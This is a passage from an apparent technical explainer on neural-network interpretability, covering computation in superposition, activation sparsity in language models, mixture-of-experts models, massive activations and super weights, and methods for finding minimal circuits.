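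This can fail when a third feature is active. If a poem mixes French and German, neurons A to F all have a value of 1 and only G is silent. The three correct pairs then read 1, but so do 12 others, including "French and legal", so no cut-off can separate the correct pairs from the rest.

Larger networks make false readings smaller by averaging over more neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 40,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 1/20. About 100 neurons then read any given pair of features, such as "French" and "poetry", and about five of those also read any given third feature, such as "legal". A French legal text that is not a poem therefore makes about five of the 100 "French poetry" neurons fire. The false reading is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the small network.

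Hänni and colleagues prove that, if the number of features present is fixed, the width only has to grow as a power of log d, where d is the total number of features. But Shi and colleagues point out that the term in the proof, log⁸ d, is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the 500 billion pairs of features, but far more than the width of any real model's layers.

In this version, each feature has its own input channel. If the features arrive in shared channels, the neurons' input weights first have to read them out, and every neuron picks up a small error from each feature in its subset. The required width then grows roughly as √d. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so for deep networks Hänni and colleagues add a correction layer after each computing layer to push readings back towards 0 or 1. The required width for deep networks grows roughly as d^(2/3),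 where d is now the number of features at each step of the computation. They only sketch the proof for deep networks in the main text.

They also show that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of features. Someone who knows the weights can build a readout for any pair by checking, for each neuron, whether the two features push it in the same direction. A probe could therefore find "French AND poetry" in a language model's activations even if the model never learned to compute it.

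### The number of weights sets a limit

How few neurons could any design manage? Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, answer this for a family of tasks. Each task is a list of d′ ANDs of chosen pairs of features, in a chosen order, and the network design must be able to compute any task in the family once someone sets its weights. The simplest case of their argument is a counting exercise:

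1. Two tasks that differ only in the order of their outputs are still different functions, so they need different weights.
2. There are d′! possible orders, and B bits of weights can distinguish at most 2^B of them.
3. B must therefore be at least log₂(d′!), which grows as d′ log d′.

For a million ANDs this comes to about 18.5 million bits. If the layer is a single square matrix with eight bits per weight, it needs at least 1,520 channels. In general, an m-by-m matrix has m² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the width must grow at least as fast as √(d′ log d′) to compute d′ features. To store d′ features, the width need only grow as log d′, if the number of features present at once is fixed. So m channels can store exponentially many features but compute only about m²/log m, ignoring constants.

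The bound holds even for networks that make mistakes, provided they are right on more than half of a specified set of inputs. Adler and Shavit prove this by choosing tasks whose correct outputs differ on many of those inputs, so the same weights can't meet this threshold for two tasks.

They also construct a network that comes close to the limit. With a constant number of layers and a width proportional to √d′·log d′, it computes any task in the family exactly when at most two features are present. Its inputs and outputs both use shared channels, so another such network can follow it. If a feature takes part in only a few ANDs, each of those ANDs gets its own random set of neurons, and the weights send both of its input features to that set. A feature that takes part in many ANDs instead gets its own reusable set of neurons, much as in the seven-neuron example.

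Allowing k features to be present increases the width of this construction by a factor proportional to k·2^k, times a logarithm. For ten features, k·2^k is 10,240.

The networks of Hänni and colleagues don't contradict the lower bound, even though they compute about d²/2 ANDs with a width of roughly √d and the bound would require a width of at least order d. Computing the AND of all pairs is a single task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. For the same reason, the bound doesn't limit any one specialised function. A trained model computes one function, which may be regular enough to fit into a much smaller network. The bound is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and more layers or more bits per weight reduce the required width. Adler and Shavit regard their result as a limit on how far people can compress models. Shi and colleagues reply that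 this conclusion would require showing that a given model's task meets the bound's assumptions.

The number of channels may not be what limits computation. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many channels the stored vector needs if a separate threshold unit reads the AND of each pair of features. For a million features with ten present, its approximate formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 channels, depending on the cut-off and how success is defined. Vompa's formula required a similar number, 1,530, just to read the features. But the network would also need 500 billion units, one for each pair.

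Because the units share their readings, one badly misread feature can spoil many ANDs at once. Li and colleagues show that the average number of errors can therefore be large even when almost every input produces none. The definition of success matters because keeping that average close to zero takes more channels than getting every output right on nearly every input.

### Packing small networks into a large one

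The counting argument also limits how many independently chosen circuits a network can contain. Suppose a large network must be able to contain any collection of T small networks, each with n weights. Its weights must specify all the small ones, so it needs at least T × n weights at the same precision.

This still leaves a lot of room for sharing neurons. Suppose each small network has ten neurons that read ten channels, and a large network has 10,000 neurons that read 10,000 channels. If the small networks shared no neurons, the large one could hold 1,000 of them. But each small network has only 100 input weights, and the large network has 100 million, enough to describe a million small networks.

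To get closer to the higher number, the large network represents each neuron of a small network by several of its own neurons and averages them. Each neuron in the large network is then shared by many small networks, which is harmless as long as few of these are active at once. This applies the idea of the AND construction to arbitrary circuits.

Computing in superposition is harder over several layers in a row. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) reports that errors blow up from layer to layer in an earlier version of this construction, contrary to the original calculation. In the revised construction, most of the error comes from active circuits leaking signal into inactive ones. Each circuit uses only a small share of the large network's neurons, and Linsefors expects the same of almost any construction that computes in superposition over several layers.

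A later example, *Rotations in Superposition*, relies on no two circuits sharing more than one neuron, just as no two pairs did in the seven-neuron network. It copies one of its signals across six pairs of neurons. More copies would average out more of the error, but some circuits would have to share two neurons.

### The dispute over 100 functions and 50 neurons

All of these networks have weights that someone designed. In 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example of training finding something similar. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. The obvious solution is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than that solution would, and all 100 functions appeared to work about equally well. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence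 that the network computed more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network first placed its inputs along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions overlap slightly, so each output also received a little of every other input. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this. In effect, their target was

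ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

Bhagat and colleagues varied M to test whether it was responsible for the advantage on sparse inputs. Without M, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with M also fell back to the loss of the obvious solution when they trained it further without M. Increasing the size of M's entries lowered the loss until they reached about 0.03. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 of the 100 directions in which M added most to the output. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues also didn't work out the whole mechanism. A network they built by hand from M alone beat the obvious solution but not the trained network.

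Squared error doesn't reward sharing in this task because the 100 outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons' values and can therefore vary in at most 50 independent directions. Without the mixing term, the correct outputs vary equally in every direction, apart from a small effect of their averages, so about half of the variation is out of reach whatever the neurons compute. The obvious solution, which ignores 50 of the functions, loses no more than that. If each input is nonzero 2% of the time, no network of this shape can beat it by more than 0.75%. The mixing term makes the targets vary more in some directions than in others, so a network can gain by covering the 50 directions with the most variation. This fits what Bhagat and colleagues saw in the weights.

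The toy networks in the previous section did share channels under squared error, but they applied a ReLU to each feature's readout, so their outputs could vary in more directions than they had channels.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With squared error, their network learned only half of the functions. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. One error of 1 and 25 errors of 0.2 both total 1 when squared. With the fourth power, the single error still counts as 1 but the 25 small errors total only 0.04, so spreading the error over many outputs makes the loss 25 times smaller.

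The network now learned all 100 functions about equally well. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect. Solutions without sharing had a fourth-power loss at least 26 times as high.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of how the trained network works. Each feature has a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its code and slightly negative for the others. The output weights approximately reverse this step. To test whether the code identifies the feature, they took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons in another feature's code. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the strongest output. They also replaced all the weights with a simplified version defined by only the list of codes and three numbers, and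 the loss rose by 13%. Codes they designed did equally well, provided the overlaps were small.

This is good evidence that training can produce a shared code for computing, though only in one small network. The code resembles the AND construction, but it performs a different task, and its outputs are only about 81% as strong as they should be. The outputs stay low because stronger ones would also leak more into the outputs of absent features. In a version ten times as large, the errors were again spread evenly over the features, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether the larger network used the same kind of code.

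In a separate study, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the same contrast between the two losses. They trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons and compared each code's interference with the smallest average possible for its numbers of features and neurons. Networks trained on squared error had at least 18 times this minimum under the best linear readout, while those trained on fourth-power error came within 0.02% of it. They warn against taking the second result as a sign of an especially good code, since random directions also come very close to the minimum. The large excess under squared error is more informative, because it means a linear readout can hardly recover some of the features.

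### Feature channel coding

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for codes in networks that learned logical formulas and found a pattern they call *feature channel coding*. Their "feature channel" is a set of neurons that together compute one new feature, so it contains several channels if "channel" means a single coordinate.

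Their simplest example computes the AND of inputs 3 and 6. Both inputs connect with weight 1 to neurons 4 and 10 and to no others. With a bias of −1, each of these two neurons computes the whole AND by itself. Each AND has its own set of neurons, and the sets may overlap a little. An input that takes part in several ANDs connects to the neurons of each, whereas in the seven-neuron example each input used the same set of neurons for all its pairs. Adler and Shavit had used the same method in their theoretical construction for features that take part in few ANDs.

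Adler and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce something like this in small networks, mostly with one hidden layer. For some of these networks, they could recover the complete formula from the pattern of positive and negative weights alone. The patterns emerged gradually during training and were much more common than chance would predict. When the formulas became too long for the codes to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks didn't seem to have another method.

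Other trained networks use different solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. That network had plenty of weights, so it doesn't test how close training can get to Adler and Shavit's limit. All the evidence for these codes comes from small networks and artificial tasks, most of them with true-or-false inputs.

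### Several inputs at once

Earlier work shared a network between inputs rather than features. In *DataMUX* (2022), Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues trained transformers to process several texts in one pass. A first layer applies a different fixed linear transformation to each text and combines the transformed texts into one representation of the usual size. The transformer processes this mixture, and a final layer separates it into one result for each text.

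They tested this on MNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With 20 inputs at a time, the transformer processed up to 11 times as many per second, and its accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. With 40 inputs, it was up to 18 times as fast and lost less than 4 points. In a 2023 follow-up, *MUX-PLMs*, Murahari and colleagues used such mixtures from pretraining onwards. These models were two to five times as fast as ordinary ones, with a loss of 1% to 4% over a broader set of tasks.

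DataMUX can process many inputs together without reaching the limit on how many different functions a network can compute, because the network performs the same task on every text and its weights only have to encode that task once. However, a mixture of 40 texts can contain up to 40 times as many features as one text, so it is less sparse and we would expect more interference.

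## Why does a model keep working when most of its channels are silent?

A channel that is silent on an input adds nothing to the output, so removing it for that input does not affect the result. But the same channel may be active on the next input, and a model that had permanently lost it would then make an error. The effect of removing channels therefore depends on whether they were exactly zero or merely small, and on whether they are restored for the next input.

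### Zero, small and gone

The output of a feed-forward block with n neurons is the sum of their fixed vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by the neuron's activation aⱼ:

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

If neuron j's activation aⱼ is exactly 0, its contribution to the output, aⱼvⱼ, is also 0, whatever vⱼ is, so skipping the neuron leaves the output unchanged. The zeros can also be discarded during training. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stores only the nonzero activations and one bit per neuron to mark where they were, which is enough to compute the weight updates exactly. In two models with many zeros, this cut the memory needed per token by about 30%.

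Skipping zeros saves less time than the number of zeros would suggest. The zeros are in different places for every input, so the computer has to find them again each time. Ordinary processors are also built for dense, regular blocks of numbers (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021, *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*). In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), specially written software made a two-billion-parameter model about 20% faster at processing text, although more than 99% of its neurons were silent on a typical token.

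Small activations are a different matter. If D is the set of neurons whose activations we replace with zero, the output changes by the sum of aⱼvⱼ over D. If none of these vectors is longer than V, the length of this error is at most

V × (the sum of |aⱼ| over D).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 neurons have an activation of 1, the other 980 have an activation of 0.01, and every vⱼ has length 1. Silencing the 980 weak neurons gives an error of at most 980 × 0.01 = 9.8, which occurs if all 980 vectors point the same way. If all 1,000 vectors are at right angles to each other, the error is only √(980 × 0.01²), or about 0.31, while the full output has a length of about 4.5. Depending on the directions, the error can therefore be about 7% of the output's length or larger than the output itself.

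A small total error can still remove one feature. If only one weak neuron writes the direction for "legal", silencing it changes the output by just 0.01, but later layers lose the information that the text is legal. The bound also covers only one block, and later blocks can amplify or dampen the error. We have to run the model to measure how much thresholding (setting activations below some size to zero) degrades it.

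Permanent removal causes an error on every input that would have activated the missing neurons. Suppose each input activates 20 of 1,000 neurons, and all sets of 20 are equally likely. If we delete half the neurons, an input keeps ten of its 20 on average, and the chance that it keeps all of them is about one in 1.3 million. So deleting 50% of the neurons damages practically every input, even though 98% of them are silent on any one input. Real networks are less uniform than this. Some neurons may never fire or may duplicate others, and deleting those costs little. (How much of a network one particular task needs is the subject of the next section.)

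### How many patterns can 20 active channels form?

If 20 of 1,000 channels are active, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the 20. The choice of channels can therefore carry up to 138 bits of information, in addition to any carried by their values.

Zhu and colleagues derive a formula that separates these two parts. If each channel is nonzero with probability q, and a nonzero value takes b bits, the information per channel is at most

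h(q) + qb,

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the information in whether the channel is active. With 1,000 channels, q = 0.02 and 15-bit values, the positions account for about 141 bits. This is slightly more than 138, because the number of active channels can now vary. The values account for up to 300 bits more. Storing all 1,000 channels in the usual 16-bit format would take 16,000 bits. Any correlation between channels lowers the true information content further.

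A layer can have far more possible patterns of active channels than readable features. For example, if each of 1,000 channels stands for one feature and each input contains 20 features, 3.4 × 10⁴¹ patterns are possible, but the layer stores only 1,000 features.

Could each pattern stand for a feature of its own instead? Many patterns differ from one another in a single channel. If a readout averages the 20 channels of its feature, a text with one feature would give such a neighbour a false reading of 19/20. To keep false readings at 1/4 or below when one feature is present, any two features may share at most five channels. We can then bound their number:

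1. No group of six channels can belong to two features, because those features would share six channels.
2. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ groups of six among 1,000 channels.
3. Each feature contains 38,760 of these groups, so there is room for at most about 35 billion features.

Even this limit holds only when one feature is present at a time. When several are present, the false readings add up, and the tighter limits from the earlier sections apply.

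### How many neurons are exactly zero?

The best-known measurements come from Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 ReLU neurons in each feed-forward block. Before training, about half of the neurons were active on any token, because random weights are as likely to give a positive input as a negative one. After training, an average of about 3% were active (3.0% in the paper's abstract, 2.7% in its breakdown by layer), or roughly 80 to 90 neurons per block. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. In ViT-B/16, an image model, 6.3% of neurons were active.

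Almost every neuron in a trained T5-Base is silent on most tokens but active on some. Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in the first layer fired over about 410,000 tokens. A few fired on around half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than one in ten. None was completely dead, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers looked similar. The 3% average therefore doesn't come from a fixed 3% of neurons that are always active while the rest are dead. Skipping neurons on the tokens where they are silent doesn't change the model's output, but deleting them would harm the model because it uses them on other tokens.

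More recent models that use ReLU or squared ReLU are also sparse. *SparSEEty* (2026), a paper on extracting tokens from systems that exploit activation sparsity, reports that the average neuron is active 1.5% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues found that 92.7% of the activations in the feed-forward blocks of Nemotron-H-8B were exactly zero. This share varied little across 256 batches of text, and was 91.8% in the least sparse batch. They also tracked a small model with 162 million parameters during training, and its share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82%.

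Cetin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per block. On an average token, 911 of the neurons in a block (16%) were active. When the team added a mild penalty on the sum of absolute activations to the training loss, the average fell below 30 neurons (about 0.5%), while mean accuracy on seven tasks went from 46.4% to 46.2%. With stronger penalties, performance began to fall.

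The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens. In most layers, at least one token activated more than ten times the average, so a model that uses 30 neurons on average may need several hundred for some tokens. Fragments of web addresses and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", activated the fewest neurons, and the token that follows them is easy to guess. Words that are informative about the topic, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text, which have little or no earlier context.

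### How many small activations can current models spare?

Most current language models use smooth activation functions, usually SiLU or GELU, instead of ReLU. These functions almost never output exactly zero, so counting zeros doesn't show how many activations a model needs. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many activations a model can do without. For each token and each block, they kept just enough of the activations with the largest absolute values to reach a chosen share p of the total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. By the bound above, the error in a block's output is then at most V(1 − p) times the sum of all absolute activations.

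They lowered p step by step and measured accuracy on nine standard tasks, including common-sense reasoning and trivia questions. They define *critical sparsity* as the largest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives this share for the neurons in the feed-forward blocks and for the residual stream channels that the blocks read.

| Model | Neurons, pretrained | Neurons, instruction-tuned | Block input, pretrained |
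|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% | 35% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% | 43% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% | 51% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44% | 45% | 28% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% | 54% |

Larger models usually keep working with a larger share of their channels silent, most clearly in the Gemma family. The Qwen models follow this trend less closely, since the pretrained 3B model tolerates a larger silent share than the 7B and 32B models. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because width and depth grow unevenly in that family. In every row, the residual stream tolerates a smaller silent share than the neurons do. This fits the earlier point that the stream's individual dimensions have no special status, since a feature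 there is likely to be spread over many of them.

These percentages depend on the test. Critical sparsity differed considerably from task to task, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text may silence too many channels on another. Szatkowski and colleagues also used the same rule for all layers, and they expect that tuning it to each layer would silence more channels. The 92.2% that Tigges and colleagues silenced in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B isn't directly comparable, because they measured the damage by the rise in loss, not by accuracy.

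### Is there a fixed core of neurons?

Half of a model's activations may be dispensable on each token, but the important half changes from token to token. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest activations and measured the share of channels that stayed active on every token of a text. That share fell roughly exponentially as the text got longer. Even when they silenced only 10% of the activations, it was hard to find channels that were always active.

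As a text gets longer, fewer neurons have been active on every token and more have been active on at least one. If each neuron is active on 90% of tokens, independently each time, its chance of being active on 100 tokens in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Of the 14,336 neurons in one block of Llama3.1-8B, we would expect fewer than one to be active on all 100. If each neuron is instead active on only 2% of tokens, about 87% will be active at least once in 100 tokens. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to activate similar neurons, so both changes are slower.

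Xu and colleagues also measured how much thresholding raises perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better). They used an existing method called TEAL to silence the weakest inputs to weight matrices in both the attention and feed-forward blocks throughout the model. Silencing 25% of the inputs barely raised Llama3-8B's perplexity, from 6.75 to 6.88, but perplexity rose to 8.34 at 50% and 11.62 at 60%.

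Part of this loss is easy to repair. If the silenced channels would have added nearly the same vector to the output on every input, we can leave them silent and add that vector back as a constant. Xu and colleagues trained such constants for each layer so that the thinned-out model's predictions matched the original's as closely as possible. They call these constants *spontaneous neurons*, after brain cells that fire without a stimulus, though they are added to the model rather than found in it. After training, each constant becomes an ordinary bias and needs no extra multiplication.

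With these constants, perplexity fell from 8.34 to 7.83 at 50% and from 11.62 to 9.63 at 60%, recovering about a third and two-fifths of the loss, respectively. At 25%, where there was little loss to recover, the constants raised perplexity slightly, from 6.88 to 6.92. Xu and colleagues think that thresholding makes a model unstable because it leaves no channels that are active on every input. The improvement is consistent with this, but it would also occur if the small activations didn't average to zero. Either way, most of the loss remained, so much of what the weak channels contribute depends on the input and no constant can replace it.

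Xu and colleagues also compared their method with six ways of permanently deleting weights from Llama3-8B, all at 50% sparsity, and theirs did better. We would expect this if different inputs need different parts of the network. However, their method also used the trained constants, and the other methods deleted individual weights rather than whole channels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing channels separately for each input.

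### Why do neurons fall silent?

One explanation is that the data has sparse features. Neurons that detect recipes, for example, stay silent on a text about tax law. If this were the only reason, a network trained on data without sparse features should have dense activations.

Li and colleagues tested this with an image classifier. In one experiment, they replaced all the training labels with random ones. In another, they replaced each picture with random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active after training. Some layers were sparser and others denser than after normal training, but none came close to the original 50%.

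Memorisation might explain these two results. A network trained repeatedly on the same random pictures can memorise them, and "this is picture 4,812" is a very sparse feature, so the network may have created sparse features of its own. Li and colleagues ruled this out in a third experiment by generating new random pictures and labels throughout training and never repeating one, which left nothing to memorise or learn. The middle layers were clearly denser, with about 10% to 20% of neurons active, but still far below 50%.

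So neurons fall silent even without sparse features in the data. Such features may still make a network sparser, and they help explain which neurons are active on which text. But an input that activates few neurons doesn't necessarily contain few features.

Li and colleagues suspect the training process itself, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the network's output is y = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, and the loss is half the squared distance between y and a target t. At the start of training, the vectors vⱼ are random, average out to zero, and have nothing to do with each other or with the target. If s is their average squared length, the expected loss is

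½(‖t‖² + s(a₁² + … + aₙ²)).

Each active neuron increases the error, because it adds noise that is as likely to point away from the target as towards it. Training therefore begins by reducing activations. Once a ReLU neuron's input falls below zero, its activation is zero, and so is the gradient that could raise it again for that input. Li and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, also pushes activations down at first.

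The proof covers only the beginning of training. After some updates, the vectors vⱼ depend on the targets, and raising an activation can reduce the loss. Li and colleagues therefore rely on measurements for the rest of training, which show that the share of active neurons falls early and then stays low. The proof explains well why the share drops below 50%, but it doesn't predict whether it will settle at 3% or 16%.

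The experiment with the activation penalty suggests that the exact number of active neurons doesn't matter much to the task. Cetin and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with under 30 active neurons as with 911. A retrained model could therefore do these tasks with much less activity than the model that had no penalty. Silencing all but 30 neurons in the original model would probably have reduced accuracy much more, because its weights had not adapted to working with so few.

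Li and colleagues also found that models work well when only the k largest activations in each block are kept throughout training. T5 came close to its normal accuracy with k = 64. An image model with k = 128 reached 74.8% accuracy on clean data, against 74.9% for the ordinary version, and did better when 40% of the training labels were wrong, at 62.1% against 59.4%. At least some of the weaker activations in the ordinary model seem to have helped memorise the wrong labels.

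Redundancy is a third possible explanation. If several neurons add nearly the same vector, the model can lose one of them and keep most of the signal. This would explain why large models tolerate more thresholding. Szatkowski and colleagues found some support for this when they estimated how many directions the activations effectively spread over. Relative to the width, this number falls as models get larger. But it doesn't reliably predict tolerance. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which is the gate. The gates spread over about as many directions as the final activations, yet the model tolerates much less silence in the gates.

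When Li and colleagues made the blocks of T5 wider and kept everything else fixed, the percentage of active neurons fell, but the number active on each token rose. Redundancy therefore also can't mean that a wide model is just a narrow one with spare copies. In the models that Cetin and colleagues trained with a penalty, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 to 24 as model size increased from 0.5 to two billion parameters, but those models differed in more than width, and the penalty favored using fewer neurons.

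Training dynamics are the best-supported explanation for why neurons fall silent, but sparse features and redundancy better explain why the model keeps working when they do.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. They replace the single feed-forward block of a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router gives every expert a score and selects the few with the highest. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the input x, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, the layer's output is

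y = the sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over the selected experts.

The other experts have a weight of exactly zero, so skipping them doesn't change the output. It also saves time, because the computer can skip a whole block at once instead of looking for scattered zeros.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token. It selects eight of the 128 experts in each layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion for each token, or less than 5%. All of a model's parameters still have to be available, because the next token may use different experts.

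A mixture-of-experts model can also work with silent channels inside the experts its router selects. Szatkowski and colleagues applied their thresholding rule to Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that its experts tolerate about as much sparsity as ordinary feed-forward blocks, and that some individual experts tolerate considerably more.

We might expect experts to share their neurons among fewer features. If the router sends French texts to one expert and computer code to another, neither expert needs room for both, and features in different experts can't interfere with each other inside the experts. But all the experts add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the pressure to share channels remains there.

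*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports results from probes restricted to a limited number of neurons. If a concept is spread over dozens of neurons, a probe that uses only one should do badly and improve as more are added. This happened in ordinary models. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score, and the results varied less between concepts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, likewise found that models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time have more features with their own neuron. Changing the frequency or importance of features did not produce the abrupt jumps that Elhage and colleagues saw in ordinary toy networks.

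Both results suggest less sharing within experts. The probe result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it covers only the concepts that the researchers chose to test. A neuron that perfectly separates French texts from all the others in a test set may also respond to something the test set doesn't contain.

### Channels and weights a model can't do without

A few channels are exceptions to this. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described *massive activations*, a handful of values in the residual stream that can be 100,000 times as large as typical ones. They occur in the same few channels for very different texts, usually at particular tokens such as the first one, and their size hardly depends on the input. Setting just a few of them to zero ruins the model, but its performance is almost unchanged if they are set to their average value instead.

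The later layers evidently depend on massive activations as constants, much as they would on a bias. These activations carry hardly any information about the text, but the network learned its weights with them present.

Very large activations can mislead any method that judges channels by size. Suppose one activation is 10,000 and 999 others are 1. The large one makes up 91% of the total, so a rule that keeps 90% of the total keeps only that channel and silences the 999 that may distinguish one text from another. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why some layers of Gemma3-27B seemed extremely sparse. Even when the rule is set to keep everything, it can drop the smallest values in those layers, because they are lost to rounding next to the large one.

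A single weight can be just as critical. Yu and colleagues, also in 2024, found what they call *super weights*, typically in an early feed-forward block. Removing one of these from the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B raised the model's perplexity about a thousandfold and left its answers no better than guesses. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage. The super weight helps produce a massive activation, which later layers carry forward.

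When researchers use ablation to find where a behaviour is stored, the result can depend on the value they substitute. Replacing a massive activation with zero breaks every behaviour they test, so the channel looks essential to all of them. The same channel looks irrelevant if they substitute its average value, because the behaviours don't change.

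## How much of a network does a single behaviour need?

A single behaviour may need only a tiny part of a network. In one small language model, 12 components are enough to choose the quotation mark that closes a string. But the number varies widely with the network and the method. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that an image classifier needs about 11,000 components, on average, to recognise one class of object.

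The previous section covered which neurons are active on a single token. This section is about whether one fixed set of components can handle every input of a certain kind, such as every unclosed string.

### How do researchers find a minimal circuit?

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, search for small circuits in this way:

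1. They choose a task with a clear score. For example, the model reads Python code with an open string and has to predict a single or a double quotation mark.
2. They divide the network into *nodes*. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes.
3. They give each node i a switch mᵢ, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The node's activation xᵢ becomes mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μᵢ, where μᵢ is its average activation over the training text.
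4. They leave the weights alone and train the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes that stay).

The constant λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for removing one more node. Each switch is on when an adjustable number is positive. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the training updates use a smooth curve instead. At the end, Gao and colleagues keep just enough nodes to reach a target loss, normally 0.15. At this loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

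The search may miss a smaller circuit, and Gao and colleagues could still remove some nodes by hand afterwards. But their learned switches found much smaller circuits than the usual shortcut, which estimates each node's effect from gradients and keeps the nodes with the highest estimates.

### Sufficient and necessary circuits

A circuit is *sufficient* for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when we ablate the rest of the network, and *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when we ablate only the circuit.

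Suppose neurons A and B each add 1 to the score for the right answer, and the model answers correctly whenever the score is at least 1. Either neuron is sufficient by itself, and neither is necessary, because the model still answers correctly when one is removed. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would return one neuron and miss the other. If the threshold is 2 instead, both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient by itself.

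Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure both properties on one scale. Let m(M) be the score of the whole model, m(∅) the score with every node ablated, and m(C) the score when only the circuit C works normally. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Their second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8, the rest alone 0.4 and the fully ablated model 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1.

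Arora and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, and tested whether it picks "have" over "has" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 MLP neurons brought both measures close to their ideal values. That number is about 1.4% of the MLP neurons in a single layer. It excludes attention, which the model also needs to carry information from the subject to the verb.

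Neither test shows that a circuit is reserved for one behaviour.

### What changes the size of a circuit?

The number of nodes in a circuit depends heavily on which units are counted. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many nodes when they looked for circuits among the MLP's output channels instead of its neurons, probably because those channels, like the residual stream's, have no special status.

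The value that replaces an ablated activation can matter almost as much. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on simple stories and usually got much smaller circuits by using zero instead of the average. Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name took about ten nodes with zero and, by Drori's estimate, around 100 with averages. A commenter on the post reported the opposite pattern, so zero may not always give the smaller circuit.

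A stricter test replaces each removed activation with one that the same node had on some other text. If the node is irrelevant, swapping in any of its usual values should not change the behaviour. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that this test is much harder to pass than average ablation.

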